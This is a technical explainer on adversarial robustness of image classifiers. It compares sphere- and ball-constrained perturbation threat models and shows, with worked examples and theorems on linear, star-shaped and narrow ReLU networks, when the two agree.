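# Sphere-constrained and ball-constrained adversarial perturbations, and what each says about robustness radii

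## The two threat models and what "robust at a radius" means

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone adds to a machine-learning model's input to make the model err. The usual setting is image classification, where a classifier takes an image, stored as a list of numbers x, and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker picks a list δ of the same length, adds it to x entry by entry, and gives the classifier x + δ. If x is a picture of a cat and δ is small, a person still sees the same cat in x + δ, but the classifier may well return a different label.

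The limit on the size of δ is a choice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use "threat model" for the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Only the capabilities matter here, so "threat model" will mean the set of δ the attacker may use. The ball-constrained threat model allows every δ of size at most ε, while the sphere-constrained one allows only δ of size exactly ε.

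Most of the literature uses the ball, since an attacker who can make a large change can normally make a smaller one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for instance, describes the attacker's limits as a "perturbation ball". The sphere also appears, sometimes through loose wording. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same step of an attack as a projection onto the "ε-sphere" and, a few lines later, onto the "ε-ball". An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the sphere deliberately, in an example with normally distributed data where the adversary must use a δ of size exactly ε. In that example the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, peaks on the boundary of the ball anyway, so the restriction doesn't weaken the attack, though it can weaken attacks on other classifiers a great deal.

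### Norms, balls and spheres

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry, so an L∞ limit of ε means no pixel may change by more than ε.

An image has two grey pixels, both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4) changes the image to (0.8, 0.1). The L2 norm of δ is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L∞ norm is 0.4. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 is a disc, and its sphere is the circle that bounds it. The L∞ ball of radius 0.4 is a filled square with sides of 0.8, and its "sphere" is the square's outline. δ lies on the circle and partway along one edge of the square. With three pixels, the outline becomes the surface of a cube, and people also use the word "cube" when there are more than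 three.

Real images have far more than two entries, which makes the drawing misleading. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the share of a ball's volume that lies within a distance γ of its sphere as 1 − (1 − γ/ε)^d, where d is the number of entries. For two pixels, the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 2% of the area. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with d = 3,072, less than one part in ten trillion of the volume lies further in. Drawing perturbations at random from the ball is therefore in effect drawing them from the sphere. But an attacker does not draw at random and needs only one harmful point, however little volume surrounds it, so the formula does not justify replacing the ball with the sphere when the question is about the worst case.

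### Robustness at one radius and at others

Collect the norms of all the perturbations that cause an error, and call the result N(x):

N(x) = { ‖δ‖ : the classifier gives x + δ a label other than the correct label of x }.

N(x) contains 0 exactly when the classifier misclassifies the unperturbed image. Papers differ on whether such images count. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats an adversarial example as meaningful only if the classifier classified the original image correctly.

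A classifier is *ball-robust* at ε if N(x) has no element in [0, ε], and *sphere-robust* at ε if ε is not in N(x). The *robustness radius* r* is the infimum of N(x). Suppose N(x) = [0.2, 0.3]. Then r* = 0.2. The classifier is robust in both senses at ε = 0.1, but only sphere-robust at ε = 0.4.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines "pointwise robustness" as the infimum of the ε at which some point in the L∞ ball of radius ε around x gets a different label from x. For an image that the classifier labels correctly, this equals the robustness radius N(x), because a growing ball first contains an error when its radius reaches N(x). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls a perturbation "constrained" when the attacker looks for any error within a given ε, and "optimized" when the attacker looks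 for the smallest δ that causes an error.

Ball-robustness at ε implies ball-robustness at every smaller radius because the balls are nested. If ε′ < ε, then any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε′ also has ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so an error in the small ball would also be an error in the large one.

Ball-robustness at ε is the same as sphere-robustness at every radius from 0 to ε, because each δ in the ball has some norm r ≤ ε and so lies on the sphere of radius r.

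Sphere-robustness at ε alone implies nothing about any other radius. For any set A of positive numbers that excludes ε, a classifier that errs on x + δ exactly when ‖δ‖ is in A is sphere-robust at ε but not at any radius in A. This classifier is contrived, but one whose only errors lie in a single pocket inside the ball, not touching the sphere, is also sphere-robust at ε and not at some smaller radii.

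In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measure robustness to random noise by the largest radius at which at most a chosen share of the sphere flips the label. Read literally, this definition constrains only the sphere at that radius, not the smaller spheres inside it. This doesn't matter for the linear classifiers to which they apply it, because the share of the sphere that flips the label only grows with the radius.

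In either threat model, robustness at one radius does not imply robustness at a larger one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared published defences at radii other than the one a standard leaderboard uses. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking.

That ranking rests on *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Over balls, robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because any error in the ball around an image is also in every larger ball around it. Over spheres, it can fall and then rise again. For example, one test image might have N(x) running from 0.2 to 0.3, and another might have N(x) running from 0.5 upwards.

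| Radius ε | Robust accuracy, ball | Robust accuracy, sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |

Researchers cannot check every δ, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on networks that read ballot marks. With one choice of loss function for the attack, a network had a robust accuracy of 0 at ε = 64/255 and 0.453 at ε = 255/255. True robust accuracy over a ball cannot rise with ε, because every perturbation available at the smaller budget is still available at the larger one. The attack had searched badly, and with a different loss function the measured accuracy fell steadily as ε grew. Carlini and colleagues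 recommend checking for such rises, because an attack that succeeds less often when it may change more is probably flawed. This check assumes a ball, since on spheres the true robust accuracy might rise with the radius.

### Three meanings of "full budget" under L∞

Under the L2 norm, "using the full budget" can only mean that the perturbation lies on the sphere, but under L∞ people use the phrase for three different sets.

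The largest set is the sphere itself, the whole surface of the cube, where at least one pixel changes by exactly ε and the rest change by at most ε. It includes the corners, where every pixel changes by +ε or −ε. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a number with 925 digits. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, consider only perturbations that use the entire budget, by which they mean the corners for L∞ and the whole sphere for L2. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, also search only the corners.

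The smallest set contains only the perturbation produced by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM uses the gradient of the loss at x to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction, so δ = ε·sign(gradient). Moon and colleagues explain that this lands on a corner because FGSM in effect replaces the loss with a linear approximation. Each pixel contributes separately to that approximation, so the best choice for each is one end of its range. (A pixel with a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move, and the resulting point is then not a corner.) The result is the worst corner for the approximation, but the worst corner for the actual classifier may be a different one, and the worst point of the cube may not be a corner at all.

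Suppose there are two pixels, ε = 0.1, and the loss at x rises with both pixels. FGSM then tests only the perturbation (0.1, 0.1). It skips (0.1, −0.1), which is another corner, and (0.1, 0), which is on the surface but not at a corner. A classifier that errs only at (0.1, 0) passes a test of all four corners but is not robust on the surface. Robustness on the ball therefore implies robustness on the surface, which implies robustness at the corners, which implies robustness at the FGSM point, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

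### Open balls and the limits of the pixel range

Whether a model counts as robust at ε can depend on whether the ball includes its boundary sphere. A closed ball (‖δ‖ ≤ ε) does and an open ball (‖δ‖ < ε) does not, so robustness on the open ball at ε implies sphere-robustness at every radius below ε but not at ε itself. Writers are casual about the distinction. Carlini and colleagues, for example, use "≤" to define an adversarial example and "<" to define the worst-case loss over the same perturbations.

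For real-valued images, the choice between the open and closed ball matters only when r* is exactly ε. Suppose the two-pixel classifier errs when the first pixel reaches 0.7. Then r* = 0.2 and an error occurs at exactly that distance, so the classifier is robust on the open ball of radius 0.2 but not on the closed one. If it errs only when the first pixel exceeds 0.7, r* is still 0.2 but the classifier is robust on both. Fawzi and colleagues count a point exactly on the decision boundary as an error. The difference is easier to notice for images stored in 256 whole grey levels, because at ε = 8/255 under L∞ the closed ball lets each pixel change by up to eight levels and the open ball by only seven.

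The limits on pixel values matter more. Every entry of the perturbed image must be between 0 and 1, so the attacker can only use the part of the ball or sphere inside this box. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, call the intersection of ball and box the effective threat model. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes that the zero perturbation always satisfies both constraints, so this intersection is never empty.

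A sphere has no such guarantee. A pixel at 0.5 cannot move by 0.6 without leaving the box, so for the image (0.5, 0.5) the whole L∞ sphere of radius 0.6 lies outside it. Part of the L2 sphere of radius 0.6 lies inside. The perturbation (0.6, 0) would leave the box, but (0.5, 0.33), whose length is almost exactly 0.6, would not. Beyond a radius of about 0.71, the whole L2 sphere is outside too. When the whole sphere is outside the box, no allowed perturbation can cause an error, so even a bad classifier counts as sphere-robust at that radius. A ball of the same radius contains every possible image, so robust accuracy over the ball stays at its lowest value.

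At the usual radii, which Croce and Hein give as 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, some of the sphere always lies within the valid pixel range, because any pixel can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. Other parts can fall outside it. For example, a pixel at 0.01 cannot drop by 8/255, which is about 0.03. *Square Attack* (2019) accordingly places successful L∞ perturbations at the corners of the cube except where the image limits cut a pixel's change short. If an attacker takes a full-size L2 step and then clips the pixels back into range, any clipping leaves δ shorter than ε. If an FGSM step darkens every pixel of an all-black image, clipping removes the whole perturbation. Croce and Hein found a related problem with attacks under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Earlier attacks handled the ball and the box one after the other, so they ended up closer to x than necessary and missed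 part of the allowed set.

The pixel range also limits what any defence can achieve, but this limit again depends on allowing the attacker the whole ball. Carlini and colleagues observe that at an L∞ radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. An attacker restricted to the sphere, who must change some pixel by exactly 0.5, often cannot do this. For example, if an image's pixels run from 0.2 to 0.9, it is 0.4 from solid grey, so the grey image is inside the ball but not on the sphere.

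## A linear classifier: the two models agree

A linear classifier's robustness radius has an exact formula and is the same for balls and spheres. With two possible labels, the classifier computes sign(w·x + b), where w is a list of fixed weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each entry of x multiplied by its weight. It returns one label if the score, w·x + b, is positive and the other if it is negative. Inputs with a score of exactly zero lie on the decision boundary and count as errors here.

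### The radius formula

Suppose the classifier correctly gives x a positive score. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, so δ causes an error when it lowers the score to zero or below. Whether a perturbation of a given size can cause an error therefore depends on how far it can lower the score.

The answer is a quantity called the dual norm of w. For any norm, the dual norm D is the largest value of w·v over all v of size at most 1. Multiplying v by r also multiplies w·v by r, so a perturbation of size at most r can lower the score by at most rD. An error first becomes possible when rD equals the score, which gives

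r* = |w·x + b| / D.

The absolute value covers inputs whose correct label is the negative one.

Each norm has its own dual. Under L2, w·v is greatest when v points the same way as w, and its value is then the Euclidean length of w, so L2 is its own dual. Under L∞, each entry of v can independently take any value from −1 to 1. The best choice for each entry is the sign of the matching weight, which makes w·v the sum of the absolute weights, or the L1 norm of w. Under L1, the absolute entries of v can sum to at most 1, so it is best to put the whole change on the entry with the largest absolute weight, and D is that absolute weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier in this closed form, first for L2 and then for other norms.

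Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), with no limits on the values of the entries. The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10.

| Norm limiting δ | Dual norm of w | r* | Worst δ of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| L1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each of these perturbations brings the score to zero. The L2 one, for example, moves x to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

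Spheres of radius greater than r* also contain errors. Let v be a vector of size 1 for which w·v reaches its maximum, D. The perturbation −rv has size r and lowers the score by rD, which is enough for an error at every r from r* upwards. In the example, the L2 sphere of radius 3 contains (−1.8, −2.4), which lowers the score to −5. One error is enough for the classifier to fail on a sphere, even if most of its points are harmless. So N(x), the set of sizes at which an error exists, consists of all sizes from r* upwards. The classifier is sphere-robust at ε exactly when ε is less than r*, and ball-robust under the same condition. A linear classifier that passes an exact test on one sphere is therefore robust at every smaller radius.

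The formula holds only if the classifier labels x correctly. If the classifier mislabels x, r* is 0, but the formula gives the distance to the nearest input with the right label.

All this assumes that the entries of x + δ can take any value. When part or all of a large sphere lies outside the valid pixel range, even a linear classifier can be sphere-robust at a radius where it isn't ball-robust.

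### Why FGSM is exact here

The fast gradient sign method comes from the L∞ row of the table. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from a linear model and asked which δ with no entry larger than ε in magnitude changes w·x the most. Each pixel contributes its own product, wᵢδᵢ, to the change, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The score rises most with δ = ε·sign(w) and falls most with δ = −ε·sign(w), in both cases by ε times the L1 norm of w.

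Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. If the correct label is y = 1 or y = −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−y·score)), which rises as y·score falls. Its gradient with respect to x is a positive number times −y·w, so the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w). The FGSM step ε·sign(gradient) is therefore the worst perturbation in the L∞ ball.

FGSM uses the full budget because, with a linear score, moving any pixel with a non-zero weight further in the harmful direction lowers y·score further. Scaling up the whole harmful perturbation has the same effect, since doubling δ doubles w·δ. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) states more generally that if the loss is replaced by its linear approximation at x, the worst perturbation in the ball has size ε and raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

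The norm determines the direction of the step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of FGSM for each of the three norms to attack networks that play video games. The L∞ version changes every pixel slightly, the L2 version follows the gradient, and the L1 version makes large changes to the few pixels that matter most. In the game Pong, the L1 attack drew a false ball below the real one.

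The L∞ formula also shows why a tiny change can have a large effect. If x has n entries and the average absolute weight is m, FGSM moves the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no entry changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the score can move by about 96m.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST image dataset. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25. Since the attack is exact for this model, the remaining 1% is the true robust accuracy and not just an upper bound.

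### Convex and star-shaped regions

Whether the ball and sphere models agree depends on the shape of the region around x where the classifier gives the correct label, so they can also agree for nonlinear classifiers.

A region is *convex* if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the correct region is convex and contains the whole sphere of radius ε, it also contains the ball inside that sphere. This is because any line through a point inside the ball meets the sphere once on each side of that point. Both meeting points are in the correct region, so the point between them is too.

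With two labels, the correct region of a linear classifier is everything on one side of the boundary, so it is convex. With more labels, a linear classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the correct region in this case as a convex polyhedron with at most one flat face for each wrong label. The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest face, which is the smallest value the two-label formula gives across the wrong labels. For each wrong label, the score in the formula is the gap between the correct label's score and the wrong label's score, and w is the difference between their lists of weights.

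With two labels, a convex loss would also be enough. The classifier makes an error when the loss reaches a fixed threshold, and the points where a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex region. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss of image networks becomes locally convex during training, and uses this to justify searching for attacks on the boundary of the ball.

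The argument doesn't require convexity, only that the correct region be *star-shaped* around x, which means that it contains the whole segment from x to each of its points. A ray from x that leaves such a region can't re-enter it. If the classifier is correct everywhere on the sphere of radius ε around x, then it is also correct at x + δ for any non-zero δ in the ball. Scaling δ to size ε gives a point on the sphere, which is in the correct region, and x + δ lies on the segment from x to that point.

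Every convex region that contains x is star-shaped around x, but a star-shaped region need not be convex. Suppose a two-pixel classifier errs only when both pixels rise by at least 0.3. The perturbations (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) are harmless, but their midpoint, (0.3, 0.3), causes an error, so the correct region is not convex. It is still star-shaped around x, because scaling up a perturbation that causes an error raises both pixels further, which also causes an error. N(x) again has no gaps, and it starts at 0.3 under L∞ and at about 0.42 under L2.

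Star-shapedness is sufficient for the ball and sphere models to agree, but not necessary. If one ray leaves the correct region and re-enters it, the models still agree as long as every sphere larger than r* contains an error in some other direction.

### The idea that networks are nearly linear

If a network's scores changed linearly along every ray from x, the gap between the correct label's score and any other score would also change linearly. A gap that starts above zero would then cross zero at most once along each ray, so the network's correct region would be star-shaped around x. All the results for linear classifiers about balls and spheres would then hold for the network.

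Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks are close to linear, partly because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. They attributed adversarial examples to this linearity, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They offered the success of FGSM as evidence. On MNIST, a step of 0.25 made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of images. They also found that when the maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% when they compared the maxout network with a shallow network of distance-based units, which is much less linear.

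Goodfellow and colleagues also took an image of a 4, computed its FGSM direction, and added that perturbation at many strengths, positive and negative. As the strength changed, the ten digit scores of a maxout network followed straight lines with only a few visible bends. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image. Beyond that band, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of strengths. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along this direction rather than "fine pockets".

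On that line, once a perturbation was large enough to cause an error, larger ones worked about as well, as they must for the sphere and ball models to agree. But the plot covers only one image and one line, and later measurements are evidence against near-linearity in general.

One sign of nonlinearity is that other attacks beat FGSM. On a linear classifier with two labels, no attack within the L∞ ball can beat it. With more labels, another attack sometimes can, because the gradient of the loss mixes the weights of all the wrong labels and need not lead to the nearest face of the correct region. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.031. Its accuracy was 59.7% under FGSM but only 54.0% under an attack that took 20 smaller steps. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so this gap alone does not prove that the network is nonlinear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues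 found clearer evidence. On some datasets, FGSM left some images correctly classified even at very large ε, whereas a large enough FGSM step always fools a linear classifier, however many labels it has.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper's algorithm finds every linear piece along a line through the input space. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many pieces, usually more than a random line of the same length. A network with many pieces can still be nearly linear if their slopes are similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was more than 250%. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as stated, but it doesn't settle star-shapedness. Gradients can differ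 greatly in other directions while the slope along the line changes little, and a score that bends many times may still cross zero only once.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer pieces. This casts doubt on a measure still in use. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) treats a larger loss of accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network, but a perfectly linear classifier loses no accuracy if all its inputs are further than ε from the boundary.

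*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) examines a network that told ships from planes using 200 numbers derived from each CIFAR-10 image. Of the straight lines between pairs of correctly classified test ships, 11% left the "ship" region and came back, so the region is neither convex nor star-shaped around the ship at either end of such a line. (The paper calls the region "star-shaped", but in the looser sense that a path of straight segments joins each pair of ships.) Two different photographs are usually much further apart than the ε of an attack, however, so these lines are weak evidence about small balls.

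They also tested the radius formula with the network's gradient in place of w. It underestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 2 for the nearest images, and by up to 20 or more for others. The gradient's direction was more useful than the estimated distance. Moving in that direction until the label changed gave, on average, 1.06 times the smallest distance they could find.

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives some support to a weaker version of the idea. Most networks, like linear classifiers, withstand large amounts of random noise, which suggests that their boundaries are simple near typical images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also found the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images across large, continuous sets of directions. They take this as evidence against isolated adversarial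 examples. But at every boundary point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. A convex region's boundary can't do this, so the correct regions were not convex, although training on adversarial examples made the boundaries flatter. Their method can't show whether these regions are star-shaped, because it looks for only one boundary crossing in each direction and does not check whether the correct label returns further out.

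## A classifier with an enclosed error region: the two models disagree

A classifier can be right everywhere on a large sphere around an input and still make errors well inside it. Suppose inputs are points in the plane, x is (0, 0), and the classifier errs only on a disc of radius 0.2 centred on (1, 0). The disc contains points at every distance from 0.8 to 1.2 from x, so N(x), the set of perturbation sizes at which an error exists, runs from 0.8 to 1.2. At radius 2, the classifier is therefore sphere-robust but not ball-robust, and its robustness radius is 0.8.

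With a linear classifier, if a perturbation causes an error, any larger perturbation in the same direction does too. Here (1, 0) causes an error but (2, 0) does not. An attacker restricted to the sphere of radius 2 will find no errors, but could find some by searching the whole ball. The disc takes up 1% of the ball's area, so about one in a hundred random perturbations would land in it. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a round error region with the same ratio of radii would take up 0.1^3072 of the ball's volume, so random search would almost certainly miss it.

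### The same effect in a small network

A network with one input and three hidden units can produce this effect. Each hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. The activation here is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes

h(t) = relu(t − 1) − 2 relu(t − 2) + relu(t − 3),

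and the classifier errs when h(t) is greater than 0.5. Up to t = 1 all three units output zero. The first unit then makes h rise with slope 1, the second turns the slope to −1 at t = 2, and the third flattens it again at t = 3.

| t | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Let x = 0. The classifier has one input variable, so the sphere of radius 3 consists of two points, −3 and +3, and h is zero at both. A change of +2, which is inside the ball, raises h to 1 and causes an error. So the classifier is sphere-robust but not ball-robust at 3. N(x) contains every size strictly between 1.5 and 2.5, so the robustness radius is 1.5. FGSM would miss the error at any ε, because the gradient at x = 0 is zero.

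Two hidden units are enough for the same error region, since 1 − relu(t − 2) − relu(2 − t) equals 1 − |t − 2|, which is greater than 0.5 on exactly that interval. For n inputs, the classifier can add up one such bump per input and err when the total is greater than n − 0.5. This happens only where the distances of the n entries from 2 sum to less than 0.5, a small diamond-shaped region around (2, 2, …, 2). One hidden layer of 2n units computes the total.

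### When exactly the models disagree

In both examples, the sphere surrounds the errors without touching them. This is the only way the two models can disagree. The pieces of the error region are its largest connected parts. A classifier that is sphere-robust at ε fails to be ball-robust at ε if and only if some piece lies wholly inside the ball.

One direction is immediate, because if a connected piece of the error region lies inside the ball, any point of it is an error in the ball. For the other direction, suppose the classifier is sphere-robust at ε but errs at some point p in the ball. The sphere contains no errors, so p is less than ε from x. Consider the connected piece of the error region that contains p. If it also had a point more than ε from x, it would have a point exactly ε from x, because the piece is connected and distance varies continuously. That point would be an error on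 the sphere, which contradicts sphere-robustness. So the whole piece lies inside the ball.

The proof works for every norm and every classifier. It also implies that if every piece of the error region is unbounded, sphere-robustness at any radius implies ball-robustness at that radius. Every piece is unbounded when the correct region is convex or star-shaped, and some network designs also guarantee this.

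### Networks that are too narrow to enclose a region

The simplest such design has fewer units in the first hidden layer than the input has entries. Each unit depends on the input only through a weighted sum w·x, so there is always a non-zero vector v for which w·v = 0 in every unit. For example, if the first layer has a single unit with weights (3, 4), v can be (4, −3). Adding any multiple of v to the input leaves the network's output unchanged, so an error inside the ball can be moved along v to the sphere and remain an error. The later layers can have any width, provided the input reaches them only through the first.

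This argument fails when the first layer has as many units as the input has entries, but a theorem in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) covers this case too. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. A label's decision region is the set of inputs on which that label has strictly the highest score. The output layer has one unit per label and counts as a layer here, so there can't be more labels than input entries. The theorem also requires the activation function to be the ReLU or a continuous, strictly monotonic function, such as the sigmoid or the leaky ReLU (a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero).

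The proof below covers the easiest case to follow, in which every hidden layer has n units for n inputs, the weight matrices are invertible, and the activation is strictly monotonic.

1. The hidden layers never send two different inputs to the same point, so together they form a continuous one-to-one map.
2. In the last hidden layer, a label wins where it beats each of the other labels. That amounts to at most n − 1 linear inequalities. Enclosing a region in n dimensions takes at least n + 1 flat faces (three lines in a plane, for example), so the set on which the label wins in this layer is unbounded.
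3. Suppose one piece of the label's decision region in the input space were bounded. The hidden layers would map it to a bounded part of that unbounded winning set, and this part would have an edge point inside the winning set.
4. By a theorem of Brouwer's, the edge point must come from an input on the edge of the piece. But the label wins strictly at that input, so it also wins a little way beyond it. The piece would then extend past its own edge, which is a contradiction.

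The ReLU is not one-to-one, because it sends all negative numbers to zero, but this gives a piece another way to extend to infinity. If some unit outputs zero at a point of the piece, that unit's weighted sum can decrease without limit while the label stays the same. If every unit is active throughout the piece, the hidden layers are linear there and the steps above apply. For narrower layers and non-invertible matrices, Beise and colleagues approximate the network by one with invertible square matrices.

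The paper is about what narrow networks can learn and does not draw the consequence for perturbations. Suppose such a network gives a wrong label at a point p inside the ball. The connected piece of that label's region containing p is unbounded, so it must cross the sphere, and the network makes an error where it crosses. For these networks, then, sphere-robustness at ε implies ball-robustness at ε.

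Ties need separate treatment, because a point where two labels share the highest score belongs to no decision region. Count a tie as an error, and suppose the correct label wins on the whole sphere but only ties at some p inside. The scores are continuous, so on the sphere the correct label leads by at least some fixed margin m. Now subtract m/2 from that label's output bias. The new network has the same width and is still correct on the whole sphere, but it is wrong at p by a clear margin, which the theorem rules out. (If two wrong labels tie for first place at p, raising the bias of one of them by less than m/2 breaks the tie.)

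As with a linear classifier, the consequence can fail if part of the sphere lies outside the valid pixel range. A test for such a network must therefore include the points outside that range.

Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, independently proved a similar result. A network with at least two inputs, a single output and no hidden layer wider than the input can't have a decision boundary with a bounded piece. The boundary around an enclosed error region would be such a piece.

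Beise and colleagues also tested their theorem on data that a network can only classify by enclosing a region. One class lay on a sphere around the origin, and the other on a sphere of twice the radius. They trained ReLU networks with 2, 3, 8 and 20 inputs and 1, 2 or 10 fully connected layers, 100 times for each setting. No network whose width equalled the number of inputs ever reached 100% test accuracy. One extra unit per layer made it possible, though with 8 and 20 inputs some of the wider settings never succeeded either, so training can fail even where the theorem allows success. (The "adversarial spheres" dataset of Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, likewise puts the data on two concentric spheres, and these spheres do not fix the size of the perturbation.)

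Narrow networks can be useful in practice. On MNIST and two similar datasets of small greyscale images, Beise and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy with widths far below the input's 784 entries. For networks like these, an exact test on one full sphere would determine whether the whole ball contains any errors.

### What extra width permits

Typical image networks are much too wide for the theorem to apply. A CIFAR image has 3,072 entries. A first convolutional layer with 64 channels computes 64 numbers at each of the 32 × 32 positions, which makes 65,536 units, or about 21 times the width of the input. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) uses a network with such a layer for CIFAR-100, chosen because it is compact. The theorem doesn't rule out enclosed error regions in a network this wide, but it doesn't imply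 that they exist either.

Many image networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry the original image past the narrow layers. In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, Lin and Jegelka (2018) trained networks to separate a disc in the plane from a ring around it. Fully connected networks with two units per layer failed at every depth they tried. Networks with skip connections and only one unit per hidden layer enclosed the disc once they had two hidden layers. Narrow hidden layers alone therefore don't show that the theorem applies to a network.

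Without skip connections, one more unit than the number of inputs is enough to enclose a region, as the two-unit version of the bump shows for a single input. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) shows that for almost all ReLU networks with n inputs and a single hidden layer of n + 1 units, each decision region has at most one bounded piece. A two-label classifier of this kind could therefore have at most one enclosed error region.

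*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) shows that each decision region is connected if the layers never get wider from the input to the last hidden layer, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, as the leaky ReLU does. Connectedness alone would not make the sphere and ball models agree, since the inside of a disc and the plane around it are each connected. Beise and colleagues' theorem proves the missing property, that each region is unbounded.

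For the ordinary ReLU, Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs and two units in every layer, in which one label's region has two pieces. Both pieces extend to infinity, as they must under Beise and colleagues' theorem. With extra width, leaky ReLU networks can also have disconnected regions. On a two-dimensional dataset with one class in separate patches, a network with two hidden units learned a roughly straight boundary, while one with three learned a disconnected region.

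Nguyen and colleagues regard narrow networks as a danger. They rotated an image of a handwritten 1 to make two classes, one with rotations of up to 5° either way and the other with rotations of 15° to 20° either way. A leaky-ReLU network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units fitted the training images perfectly. Its region for the second class had to be connected, so it had to join the left-leaning digits to the right-leaning ones. The researchers found a path between them along which the network confidently chose the second class throughout, although many of the images looked like members of the first. A narrow network can't have an isolated error region, but it may make errors close to correctly classified images because its regions have to be connected. Such errors lower the robustness radius in both threat models.

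### Networks without bias terms

ReLU networks of any width also avoid enclosed error regions if they have no biases. Because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying the input of such a network by c multiplies every hidden unit and every score by c. The label with the highest score stays the same, so each decision region is a cone made up of whole rays from the origin.

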